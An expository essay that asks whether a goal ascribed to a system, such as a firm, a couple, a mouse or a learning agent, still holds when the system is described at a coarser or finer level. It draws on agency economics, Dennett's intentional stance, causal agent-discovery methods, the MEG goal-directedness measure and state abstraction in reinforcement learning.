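# Whether goals ascribed to a system survive a change in its level of description

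## Goals, groups and levels of description

People often explain events by ascribing goals. They say that a driver wants to get home, a company wants a bigger market share, or a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm. To ascribe a goal is to claim that a system, or a named part of it, acts so as to make a stated quantity high. Most systems that people ascribe goals to can be described in more than one way. A company, for example, is a single party to a contract, but it is also thousands of people with their own careers. The less detailed description is called the coarse level and the more detailed one the fine level (some writers say macro and micro). Whether a goal ascribed at one level still holds at another is an old question in economics and the philosophy of mind, and it has recently come up in AI safety research. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and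 Hammond, 2026) warns that several simple AI agents might form a collective agent with goals that none of them has.

### One company, described twice

A company whose founder manages it and owns all its shares can be described coarsely as a single actor that chooses inputs and outputs to maximize its profit, or more exactly its present value. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, called this description a "black box" and modelled the manager's own choices. She cares about her own wealth and about comforts that the company can buy her, such as a well-furnished office or a bigger computer than the work requires. While she owns all the shares, a dollar of company money spent on thick carpets costs her a dollar. If she sells five per cent of the shares, the same dollar of carpet costs her 95 cents, so she buys more of it and the company's market value falls. Outside buyers who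 foresee this will pay only what they expect the shares to be worth after the sale, so in the simplest version of the model the founder bears the whole fall in value.

Everybody in this story pursues a goal, yet the company's value ends up below its maximum. (It was a little below even under sole ownership, because the founder took part of her return in comforts.) Jensen and Meckling concluded that asking what the firm's objective should be is seriously misleading: "The firm is not an individual." Its behaviour, like the wheat market's, results from many people's conflicting aims, and hardly anyone credits the wheat market with intentions. The organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March had put it more bluntly in 1963, in a line quoted in Gibbons's *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (2019): "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They saw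 a firm as a coalition without a consistent set of shared goals, whose managers spent more effort on holding it together than on the outside world.

Friedman (1953) defended the coarse description against critics who complained that businessmen do not reason in the way the profit-maximising hypothesis assumes. He argued that the evidence that mattered was how they act in the market, and that what they say about their own decisions counted for very little. By that standard, "the company wants profit" could be a good claim even if nobody at the company thought about maximum profit. But the founder's carpets are still a problem for that claim, because they are reflected in the share price, which is market behaviour. So "it wants X" can seem sound in one description and false in another. Saying more than that requires an exact account of how the two descriptions connect.

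### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining a system means redescribing it with a map τ (tau) that sends several fine states to one coarse state. The fine states that τ sends to the same coarse state form a cell.

For example, each member of a couple goes to either the opera or the football without knowing what the other has chosen. The four fine states are OO, OF, FO and FF, with the first person's choice written first. The map τ sends OO and FF to "together", and OF and FO to "apart". This gives two cells of two states each, so someone who knows only the coarse state knows whether the couple met but not where each person went.

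| Fine state | Coarse state under τ | First person's utility | Second person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| OO | together | 2 | 1 |
| OF | apart | 0 | 0 |
| FO | apart | 0 | 0 |
| FF | together | 1 | 2 |

A different map could keep the first person's choice and drop the second's. It would also have two cells, {OO, OF} and {FO, FF}, but would lose different information. "The coarse level" is therefore ambiguous until we specify the map. In the maps Jørgensen and colleagues use, each coarse variable has its own block of fine variables, no two blocks overlap, and a separate function for each block turns its values into a value of the coarse variable.

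### Choices and causes

The last two columns of the table are utility functions. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Both people would rather be together than apart, but disagree about where. Game theorists call this game the battle of the sexes, and Jørgensen and colleagues use it to introduce their formalism.

A policy is a rule for choosing. Here it is a single number, the probability of going to the opera. The expected utility of a policy is the average of the utilities it may lead to, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the second person goes to the opera with probability 1/3. Going to the opera then gives the first person an expected utility of 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, the same as going to the football, which gives 1 × 2/3 = 2/3.

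A best response is a policy with the highest expected utility given everything else in the system. In the case just worked out, the two options tie, so every policy is a best response for the first person. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing policy alone. This game has three Nash equilibria: both people go to the opera for certain, both go to the football for certain, or the first picks the opera with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3.

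In the third equilibrium, the couple meets at the opera with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and at the football with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so they are together only four times in nine. An observer at the coarse level, who sees only "together" and "apart", would take the couple in either of the other two equilibria for a single decision maker who wants to be together. In the third, the observer would see a couple that is apart more often than together. Yet each person's utilities are the same in all three equilibria, and each always plays a best response.

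Goals also involve causes, since a claim about what somebody wants implies something about what they would do if circumstances changed. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from its direct causes and a noise term. In the model of the couple, the first person goes to the opera whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is no higher than her policy, and the two choices together determine the payoffs.

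An intervention sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside and lets the rest of the system respond. The difference between a variable and its rule matters for goals. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, explain it with the example of Mr Jones, who runs a sprinkler to keep his lawn green. If he is given a type of grass that needs less water, he may change his watering habits. This intervenes on the rule by which grass responds to water. If the state of the grass is changed after he has settled on a policy, the policy cannot adapt. Variables that represent such rules, including a person's policy, are called mechanism variables.

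### Dennett's intentional stance

These terms leave open when a goal ascription is justified. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's influential answer makes prediction the test. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what an object will do. From the physical stance, one works out what the object is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the object will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can predict in this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

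In Dennett's intentional stance, an observer predicts an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The observer first works out which beliefs the object ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a first rule, these are the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. The observer then works out which desires it ought to have, starting from a basic list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward where necessary. In his view, any system has beliefs and desires in the full sense if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. He adds that, in the interesting cases, only something with a complicated interior could be predicted this way.

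Dennett himself considers the obvious objection that everything would count as having goals. One could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. He replies that the ascription adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Assuming that a chess opponent wants to win does add predictive power, because a typical position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with any merit, so the assumption rules out most of them.

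But the physical stance also yields predictions, and in principle better ones. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians to whom humans are as thermostats are to engineers. They forecast the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead by tracking particles on Wall Street, without ever treating anybody as wanting anything. Dennett denies that this makes people believers only in the eyes of observers who can't do the physics. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians foresee the exact motions of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. Dennett argues that if they fail to see that countless other motions and sounds would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed something real. In the terms introduced above, all those ways of placing the order form one cell, and the Martians have no τ.

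Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made the idea more precise by proposing that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than listing every element. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every tick, a square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three turns on, and all others go off. These rules are the whole physics of this world, and anyone who applies them can predict the grid perfectly. Some configurations nevertheless behave like objects. A "glider" of five squares travels diagonally across the grid, and one could in principle build a general-purpose computer from gliders and similar pieces and have it play chess against itself. An observer could then predict the grid by computing trillions of squares through a few hundred thousand ticks, or by working out White's best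 move. The chess-based prediction can fail, since the program may play badly and stray debris may break the machine. Dennett grants that physical predictions beat intentional ones wherever the two conflict, but the computation they require is usually out of reach.

If predictive success justifies ascribing goals to a system, the ascription depends on the description used to make the predictions. Every system that passes this test also has a finer description that predicts at least as well without mentioning goals. Dennett argues that the pattern is objective, but his argument does not establish what a goal found at one level implies about another. It would be strange, for example, to say that the gliders in a chess computer built in the Game of Life want checkmate. Ascriptions may also conflict within a single level. Dennett allows that two interpreters could both predict the same woman well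 for years and still disagree about whether she will kill herself, with no deeper fact to determine which of them had identified her real beliefs and desires.

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues for an even stronger dependence on description. Samengo counts a process as goal-directed when many starting states end in a few final ones, so that the system's entropy falls. In a complete description of every particle in the universe, entropy is always zero, so there is no goal-directed behaviour. Her smaller example is a gas in two chambers, with a demon at the door between them who lets molecules pass only to the left. The gas seems to have the goal of shrinking. If we count the demon and its memory as part of the system, the entropy no longer falls and the apparent goal disappears. This second case differs from coarse-graining because it changes the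 system's boundary but not the amount of detail. A goal ascription can fail under either operation.

### Three questions about preservation

To ask whether a goal survives a change of level can mean at least three things, and writers often run them together.

Asking whether goals survive a change of level may mean asking whether the system counts as a goal-directed agent at both levels or at neither. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each citizen acts on their own utility function, and each country sets its pollution level by a voting procedure. When the procedure was "random dictator", a model that treated each country as a single agent predicted the effects of changes in citizens' preferences worse than a baseline that ignored those changes.

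Or it may concern content, meaning whether the goal is the same at both levels once τ has translated the outcomes. The couple's coarse goal of being together translates back to a fine-level utility function that neither person has, one that rates OO and FF equally. Actor-critic learning systems raise the same issue. The critic tries to predict the reward that an action will bring, and the actor picks actions that the critic rates highly. Neither component maximises the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair, seen as one agent, does. Their proof uses causal abstraction, which tests whether a coarse causal model predicts the same effects of interventions as a fine one.

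The remaining theoretical question is whether one definition of "agent" can serve at every level. Jørgensen and colleagues propose defining an agent as a mechanism variable that responds rationally to some utility function, whatever the other mechanisms are. One can try this definition on a voter, a country or half of a learning system. Cyert and March attributed goals only to individuals, whereas the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process both.

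Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The same definition of an agent may be applicable to both citizens and countries even if only the citizens satisfy it. The theory then carries across levels, but the verdict on whether there is an agent does not. The actor-critic pair contains agents at both levels, so the verdict stays the same although the content of the goals changes. Comparing that content depends on the verdict, since a level without an agent has no goal to compare, but the verdict does not depend on the content.

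## How a goal is read off a system, and what counts as the same goal

To compare goals across two levels, an observer first needs a way to find a goal at one of them. An observer who relies on prediction alone can mistake luck for purpose. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is the best possible rock for stopping the water, but nobody would say that it is trying to. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) rule out such cases with an experiment that changes the effects of a system's actions. They count the system as an agent if it would change its policy in response. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe got wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

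### A mouse on ice

The running example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position (X) matches its decision with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Heading right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3, so it should head right.

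D, X and U are object-level variables, which take a new value on every trial. Each has exactly one mechanism variable: p for X, q for U, and the mouse's policy for D. The mouse can adapt only to a change in a mechanism, so the experimenter keeps such a change in place for many trials. A change to an object-level variable lasts for a single trial.

The first step is finding which variables directly affect which. Kenton and colleagues use a "leave-one-out" method. To check whether W affects V, the experimenter fixes every variable except V, then changes W alone. If V's distribution changes for some setting of the others, they draw an arrow from W to V. In the mouse's case, two of the arrows run into its policy, one from q and one from p. If q drops from 0.9 to 0.1 while p stays at 0.75, heading left becomes the better choice. If p drops below one half while q stays at 0.9, the mouse should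 again head left, because the ice will probably carry it to the right. No arrows run into p or q, since neither the ice nor the cheese adapts to anything.

The second step separates what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. An arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism is "terminal" if it passes two checks:

- When the experimenter stops W from affecting the variables directly downstream of it, V's mechanism still responds to W's.
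- When the experimenter stops V from affecting the variables directly downstream of it, V's mechanism no longer responds to W's.

The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the policy passes both checks. It passes the first because U has nothing downstream of it, so the first cut makes no difference. It passes the second because a mouse whose decisions don't affect its position has no reason to adapt to where the cheese usually is. The arrow from the ice to the policy fails the first check, because the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the floor is once getting the cheese no longer depends on position.

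The last step labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, a utility if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. This correctly labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure always gives the right labels under five assumptions. One is that agents play best responses whatever the mechanisms are. Another excludes, among other things, separate agents with a shared utility function, which the procedure would merge into one agent.

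Whether something counts as an agent also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Suppose somebody replaces a heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat on the wall keeps switching as before, so by this test it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the training process is an agent but the fixed policy it produces generally isn't.

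### Which variables are in the model

The labels are meaningful only relative to the variables in the model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer somebody builds from it, and whether its reading is correct. Three people who apply the same procedure to this system but model it with different variables will get different results.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
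|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

None of these is a mistake. If the convention for measuring temperature changes, the designer will draw a different blueprint, and someone whose model omits the blueprint will see only that the thermometer is different. In general, if a model omits a utility, the utility label moves to the variables that directly cause it, and if it omits a decision, the decision label moves to the variables it directly affects.

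Leaving out a variable is a simple coarse-graining, because it puts all states that differ only in that variable into one cell. The verdict survives in this example, since every row has a decision maker, but the goal's content does not always stay the same. In the third row the designer's goal is to produce a certain kind of thermometer, which in the first row was only a means of getting correct readings.

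Coarse-graining the model further can also stop the procedure from finding an agent. The procedure can identify the mouse's decision only if the model includes the mouse's utility or a variable on the path to it, so it finds no agent if we drop both X and U. Kenton and colleagues note that the choice of coarse-graining may affect whether the procedure discovers agents. A coarser model can also change how many agents it finds, as with the actor-critic pair.

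Kenton and colleagues' procedure also requires someone to decide which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that one can draw essentially the same model of a mouse and its cheese with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to discover agents without prior assumptions, but it is less serious in a real experiment, where the experimenter knows whether a change lasted for one trial or a thousand.

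### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that needs no mechanism variables and gives a number in place of a yes or no. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, and base it on Dennett's idea of predictive success. To test whether a mouse is maximising U, they take each level of expected utility that some policy could reach and find the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a family of predictions for mice of every level of competence. MEG is the accuracy of the best prediction in the family, minus the accuracy of a uniform guess:

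MEG = max E[log π′(D | what the mouse sees) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of actions, π′ ranges over the family, and the average is over what the mouse really does. If there are several decisions, their terms are added together. A mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it with probability 0.8 scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

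The ceiling on MEG depends on the number of actions. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG lies between zero and the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each, and that a policy reaches the maximum if it is the only best one (or the only worst one, since MEG also counts consistent avoidance as goal-directed). Whether merging actions changes a particular score depends on which actions we merge. For a single decision, a mouse that always picks a best action scores log(n/k), where k is the number of best actions. If there are four doors, only the first has cheese behind it, and the mouse always opens that one, it scores log 4, or 1.39. If we merge the other three doors into a single action, "another door", the score halves to log 2, or 0.69, even though the mouse does the same thing for the same reason and the merger discards nothing it cares about.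 If two doors had cheese behind them, merging those two with each other and the two empty ones with each other would leave the score at log 2.

Merging can also introduce a goal that was absent from the finer description. A mouse that opens the four doors at random scores zero. In the coarse description, it opens the first door a quarter of the time and "another door" three quarters of the time. A uniform guess over two actions gives each a probability of one half, so the mouse now scores 0.13 and seems to be avoiding the cheese.

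MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the MEG score may depend on how finely one describes decisions and outcomes. They interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and a larger problem offers more opportunities to see such evidence. This is reasonable to measure, but it makes raw scores from two levels of description hard to compare.

A fixed scale only partly solves this. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by using its capabilities fully, with 0 for random performance and 1 for full goal-directedness. The top of this scale no longer depends on the number of actions, but the bottom still does, because the random baseline picks uniformly from whatever actions the description contains. Measuring the share of actions that are optimal avoids the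 baseline, but that share also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), it fell as the grids the agents had to cross became larger and more cluttered, and was lower the further an agent was from its goal.

A system's MEG score also depends on how narrowly we describe the goal. MacDermott and colleagues ran MEG on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. They widened the region from one square to four and scored an optimal policy at each size. Measured against the real reward, the score was 37.8 for one square, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. It was lower for the larger regions because more policies do well when the target is bigger. When an algorithm instead searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and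 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal confined to those squares explained its behaviour better than the real one.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider this a general problem. They ask how one could tell whether an agent has a certain goal or the same goal with an added condition, such as winning a tennis match or winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. That seems too strong where experiments are possible. In the grid, one could wall off the nearest goal squares, let the agent learn about the wall, and see whether it heads for the others. But no finite set of experiments will rule out every goal with an added condition.

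### Many goals for one behaviour

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a system as a "transducer". A transducer gives the probabilities of the system's next output and, after each output and input, becomes a new transducer for the steps that follow. It describes how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs and leaves out its internal state.

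They then imagine a teleo-environment, their term for surroundings that receive the system's actions and return sensor readings. At each step, the teleo-environment may also emit a success signal, which the system does not see. The system is optimal for that teleo-environment if no other behaviour would have a higher probability of producing at least one success. An observer can then consistently treat the system as believing that it lives in the teleo-environment and wanting success there. The teleo-environment need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

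Beliefs and goals are hard to separate in this framework. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. With probability 0.9, its first step brings a success and leads to a room where action A would bring another. Otherwise, the first step brings no success and leads to a room where action B would bring one. The system can't tell which room it is in. Its best choice is B, because in the more likely room it has already succeeded and its action doesn't matter. An observer who forgot about the goal would conclude that the system believed it was in the less likely room. McGregor and colleagues prove that an optimal system can always be credited with beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, provided it also updates as if it had not yet succeeded.

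Every system has at least one permissible interpretation of this kind, because any behaviour is optimal if success is certain whatever happens. For every deterministic system, meaning one whose inputs fully determine its outputs, there is also a teleo-environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one. We can construct it by making success permanently impossible as soon as the system departs from its actual behaviour. Random behaviour is not uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would do equally well. It can be uniquely optimal if we compare a system only with others that share its limitations, as *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows with the example of a driver who has no memory.

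This suggests that agents can't be identified by some special feature of their behaviour. McGregor and colleagues suspect that it will rarely be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does, but their framework cannot rank interpretations.

Since a transducer leaves out internal states, describing a system's insides more coarsely doesn't affect these interpretations, but describing its inputs more coarsely does. Suppose a mouse always runs towards cheese it can see, and the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. If we merge "cheese on the left" and "cheese on the right" into "cheese in sight", the mouse's behaviour looks random, because it runs left half the time and right half the time on the same input. That behaviour is no longer uniquely optimal in any teleo-environment.

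In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) interpret a machine by assigning a belief to each of its internal states. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision maker sees only part of the situation.) For the interpretation to hold, every input must move the machine to a state whose belief is the one Bayes' rule requires, and the machine's output must be the best action given that belief. Several internal states can share a belief, so an interpretation may itself be a coarse-graining of the machine. States that share a belief must then produce the same output, which excludes many ways of grouping them.

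### Which utility functions are equivalent

Even an observer who knows a system's surroundings and beliefs cannot determine a unique utility function for it. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant, which is called a positive affine transformation, does not change how policies rank by expected utility. It doesn't change the MEG score either. Because MEG also counts avoidance, the score stays the same even when the multiplier is negative, so an observer must also look at what a mouse does to tell whether it wants cheese or avoids it.

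When decisions come in sequence, rewards can vary in more ways without changing how policies rank. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, where γ is less than 1. We can assign any number Φ(s) to each state s, within fixed limits, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The next step subtracts Φ(s′), discounted by γ, which cancels the γΦ(s′) from the previous step. Over a whole history, everything cancels except −Φ for the starting state, which no policy can affect. Every policy therefore keeps its rank, even though the rewards at each step may look entirely different. In reinforcement learning, this is called potential-based shaping.

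A constant utility function makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behavior. Both of the tests above exclude it. A mouse indifferent to everything would have no reason to adapt its policy to the ice or the cheese, so Kenton and colleagues' procedure would find no utility. For a constant utility function, MEG's family contains only the uniform policy, so the score is zero.

How much else remains open depends on the experiments. A mouse that chooses cheese over nothing shows only that it prefers cheese. To find out how much it values a crumb, we could let it choose between a guaranteed crumb and a gamble that gives it a whole cheese with probability p and otherwise nothing. If it switches to the gamble when p passes 0.4, a crumb is worth 0.4 on a scale where cheese is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. Two utility functions that count as the same goal under a few interventions may therefore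 count as different goals under more. Anyone who claims that a system has "the same goal" under a fine and a coarse description needs to specify which interventions the claim covers.

### When a utility function passes through τ

Suppose now that we know the fine goal and want its coarse counterpart. Let U give a number to each fine state v. The strictest requirement is that there be a coarse utility function U\* for which

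U(v) = U\*(τ(v)) for every fine state v.

This holds exactly when U is constant on each cell. It fails for both members of the couple choosing between opera and football, because each cares where they meet and the coarse state "together" doesn't record where.

Positive affine changes to a utility function keep equal values equal, so they cannot affect whether it passes this test, but potential-based shaping can. Suppose a coarse description records which room a mouse is in, and the mouse is rewarded for being in the kitchen. The reward is then constant within each room. Adding a shaping term that depends on the mouse's distance from the door makes the reward vary within each room without changing which policies are best. So when one utility function fails to pass through τ, an equivalent one may pass.

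Constancy is more than an agent with expected utilities needs. We can split its expected utility by cells:

E[U] = sum over cells c of P(c) × E[U | c]

P(c) is the probability of ending up in cell c, and E[U | c] is the average utility of the fine states in c, weighted by their probability given c. If that average is the same under every permitted intervention, including every change of policy, we can call it U\*(c). Each policy then has the same expected utility at both levels, so the same policies are best responses at both.

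MacDermott and colleagues use this construction to prove a theorem about instrumental goals. If a decision affects a later target only through an intermediate variable, the decision scores at least as high on MEG for the intermediate variable as for the target. To prove this, they assign each value of the intermediate variable the average utility of the outcomes it leads to. They conclude that an agent with goals for next week must also have goals for tomorrow. The proof requires that the probability of each outcome, given the intermediate variable, not depend on the policy. The same argument works with a coarse state in place of the intermediate variable. But even if the agent's policy can't affect these probabilities, they may still change for other reasons.

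For example, suppose an agent chooses between two cells. Cell A contains one state worth 10 and one worth 0, and every state in cell B is worth 4. If the two states in A are equally likely, A is worth 5 on average, so the agent picks A. Then something outside the agent's control lowers the probability of the better state to 0.3. A is now worth 3 on average, so the agent picks B.

An observer at the fine level sees an agent with constant preferences responding sensibly to worse odds. At the coarse level, an observer sees only that the agent chose A over B and later B over A, with no visible change in either option, and might conclude that its goal has changed or that it has no consistent goal. The agent switches at odds of 0.4. Above that, it keeps choosing A, so the coarse ascription "it prefers A to B" still predicts its choices correctly even though the value of A is changing. If the odds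 fall only after the agent has settled on its policy, it still picks A and is worse off for it, and the coarse observer again sees no change.

We could repair the coarse description in a few ways. We could split A into its two states, which gives up some of the simplification. We could add the odds as a coarse variable, which would make the cause of the reversal visible. Or we could restrict the claim to interventions that don't change the odds. People often do this last one without saying so, when they assume that a category such as "a job at a bank" will go on containing roughly the same mixture of jobs.

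### Merging states without losing the best policy

Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked on a version of this problem for decades, because a learner with fewer states to consider can learn faster. Their standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines a coarse MDP for any map that groups states into cells. The reward and transition probabilities of a cell are weighted averages over the fine states in it, with weights that add up to 1. These weights correspond to the odds inside cell A. The map alone does not determine which weights are right, and the choice changes the value of the cell. With equal weights A is worth 5, and with a weight of 0.3 on the better state it is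 worth 3.

Bisimulation avoids the problem by letting two states share a cell only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each cell with the same probability from both. Averages of equal numbers are the same whatever the weights, so there is only one coarse MDP. Abel reports a theorem by Li and colleagues that the best policy in this MDP is also best in the original. Abel's example of a harmless merger is a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. All squares at the same distance from the exit can share a cell, because the agent's sideways position doesn't affect how soon it can get out.

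Li and colleagues also proved that looser groupings are safe. Two states can share a cell if each action has the same long-run value in both under optimal play, or even if only the best action and its value are the same. Agreement on the best action alone is not always enough. Suppose the two states in cell A, still worth 10 and 0, have the same best action, and the agent can move either to the state worth 10, with certainty, or to B. If the better state has a weight of 0.3, the coarse MDP values A at 3, so its best policy goes to B, where the agent gets 4 instead of the 10 it could have had.

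If the long-run values in a cell differ by at most ε, the loss is at most 2εR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 2 when γ is 0.9, and no policy can earn more than 10. When γ is 0.99, the bound guarantees nothing, because it is 200 and no policy can earn more than 100.

A homomorphism of MDPs goes further than bisimulation because it may also relabel the actions, in a different way for each state. For the mouse that runs towards visible cheese, bisimulation has to keep "cheese on the left" and "cheese on the right" apart, because running left earns a reward in one and nothing in the other. A homomorphism can merge them if it also renames the actions "towards the cheese" and "away from it". Rewards and transition probabilities then match, and the mouse runs towards the cheese every time. It seemed to run left and right at random in the earlier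 description because that description merged the inputs without relabelling the actions.

These methods preserve optimal policies by construction, but they start from a known reward, so an observer still inferring a system's goal cannot check in advance which mergers are safe. If the exit in the hallway were moved to the left-hand wall, for example, sideways position would matter, and the same merger would discard information the agent needs. The guarantee also holds only for the transition probabilities used to derive it. If ice along the left side of the hallway made half of the steps there fail, the agent should walk on the right, but a description that records only its distance from the exit cannot express that policy.

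## When a coarse causal model is faithful to a fine one

Merging squares in the hallway worked only until a discarded detail began to matter. Anyone who predicts a system from a summary faces the same problem, and researchers have worked out exact conditions under which a summary is enough.

### Coarse-graining and time evolution

The simplest case is a system that nobody interferes with. Suppose a shop has three loaves of bread, sells one a day and never restocks. Today's number of loaves determines tomorrow's. A coarse description that records only "in stock" or "sold out" doesn't always determine tomorrow's state, because a shop that is in stock today will still have bread tomorrow if it has two or three loaves left, but not if it has one.

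Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, says that two levels "mesh" when every coarse state has a single successor. Let T be the rule that takes each fine state to the next. The levels mesh if there is a coarse rule T\* for which

τ(T(s)) = T\*(τ(s)) for every fine state s.

We get the same result whether we let the system run and then summarise its state, or summarise its state first and then apply the coarse rule. Mathematicians say that coarse-graining and time evolution commute.

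If they don't commute, we can redraw the cells in either of two ways that Butterfield considers. In the shop, we could merge all the cells that "in stock" can lead to, but this leaves a single cell and nothing to predict. Or we could split "in stock" according to what happens next, which separates one loaf from two or three. But then the cell with two or three loaves has to be split too, because three loaves become two and two become one. If we keep splitting, we end up with the full count again.

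Lumpability is a similar condition for random systems. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. The chain is lumpable for a given set of cells if all states in a cell have the same probability of moving to each cell. If rain follows both sunny and cloudy days with probability 0.2, we can merge the two into "dry" and forecast rain using only today's coarse state. But if the probability is 0.5 after cloudy days and 0.2 after sunny ones, the forecast depends on a distinction that "dry" leaves out. Bisimulation requires lumpability under every action, as well as equal rewards.

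Exact meshing is a demanding condition. Butterfield points out that several famous equations of macroscopic physics, including the diffusion equation, describe coarse dynamics that mesh with the motion of particles only with exceptions. The match may hold only for a limited time, or fail for a small class of fine states.

Meshing is harder to explain for categories that group physically dissimilar things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave money as an example, and argued that sciences like economics still have their own laws. David Papineau objected that Fodor had assumed meshing without justifying it. Coins and bank records have little physics in common, so it needs explaining why they have the same economic effects. Papineau's explanation, which Butterfield accepts, is that selection often produces meshing. For instance, a token that nobody could spend would soon drop out of use as money.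 Selection could also explain why we can ascribe the same goal to thermostats with very different insides, since manufacturers discard designs that don't keep a room warm.

### Goal states as attractors

Butterfield also uses this framework to describe goals, following a typology by the physicist George Ellis. In his simplest model of control, one cell, C\*, is the desired coarse state, and the fine rule sends every state into it. In a more elaborate model, each individual has a goal cell that depends on its own history and its environment's. The individual changes state at random until it enters this cell, and then stays there. In both models, the goal state is an attractor, a state that the system reaches and does not leave. Butterfield concedes that random wandering doesn't deserve to be called control or feedback, but thinks one could add a rule by which the system reduces its distance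 from the goal.

A system can settle at the coarse level without settling at the fine level. A heated room may stay between 19 and 21 degrees while its temperature keeps rising and falling. If the coarse description divides temperatures into the cells "below 19", "19 to 21" and "above 21", the room enters the middle cell and stays there. If the cells are "below 20" and "20 or above", the room keeps moving between them, and an observer sees no goal. The coarse description shows the attractor, here the range from 19 to 21, only if no cell includes temperatures both inside and outside it.

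But an attractor is weak evidence of a goal. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, so it would count as goal-directed under Samengo's criterion, which requires many starting states to lead to a few final ones. Unlike the marble, the mouse on the ice changes its policy when an experimenter changes the effects of its actions. The dynamics of an undisturbed system can't reveal this difference.

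### Adding interventions

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, require two models to agree about interventions too. In addition to τ, their definition uses an intervention map ω (omega), which specifies which coarse intervention each permitted fine intervention counts as. The coarse model is an "exact transformation" of the fine one if, for every permitted fine intervention i,

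τ(result of i in the fine model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model.

The equation describes a square with two routes from a fine intervention to a coarse outcome. For a gas, one route is to work out how heating changes the motion of every molecule and then compute the temperature and pressure. The other is to translate those changes into "heat the gas" and apply a model that contains only temperature and pressure. The square commutes if both routes always give the same result, which is a probability distribution if the models contain noise.

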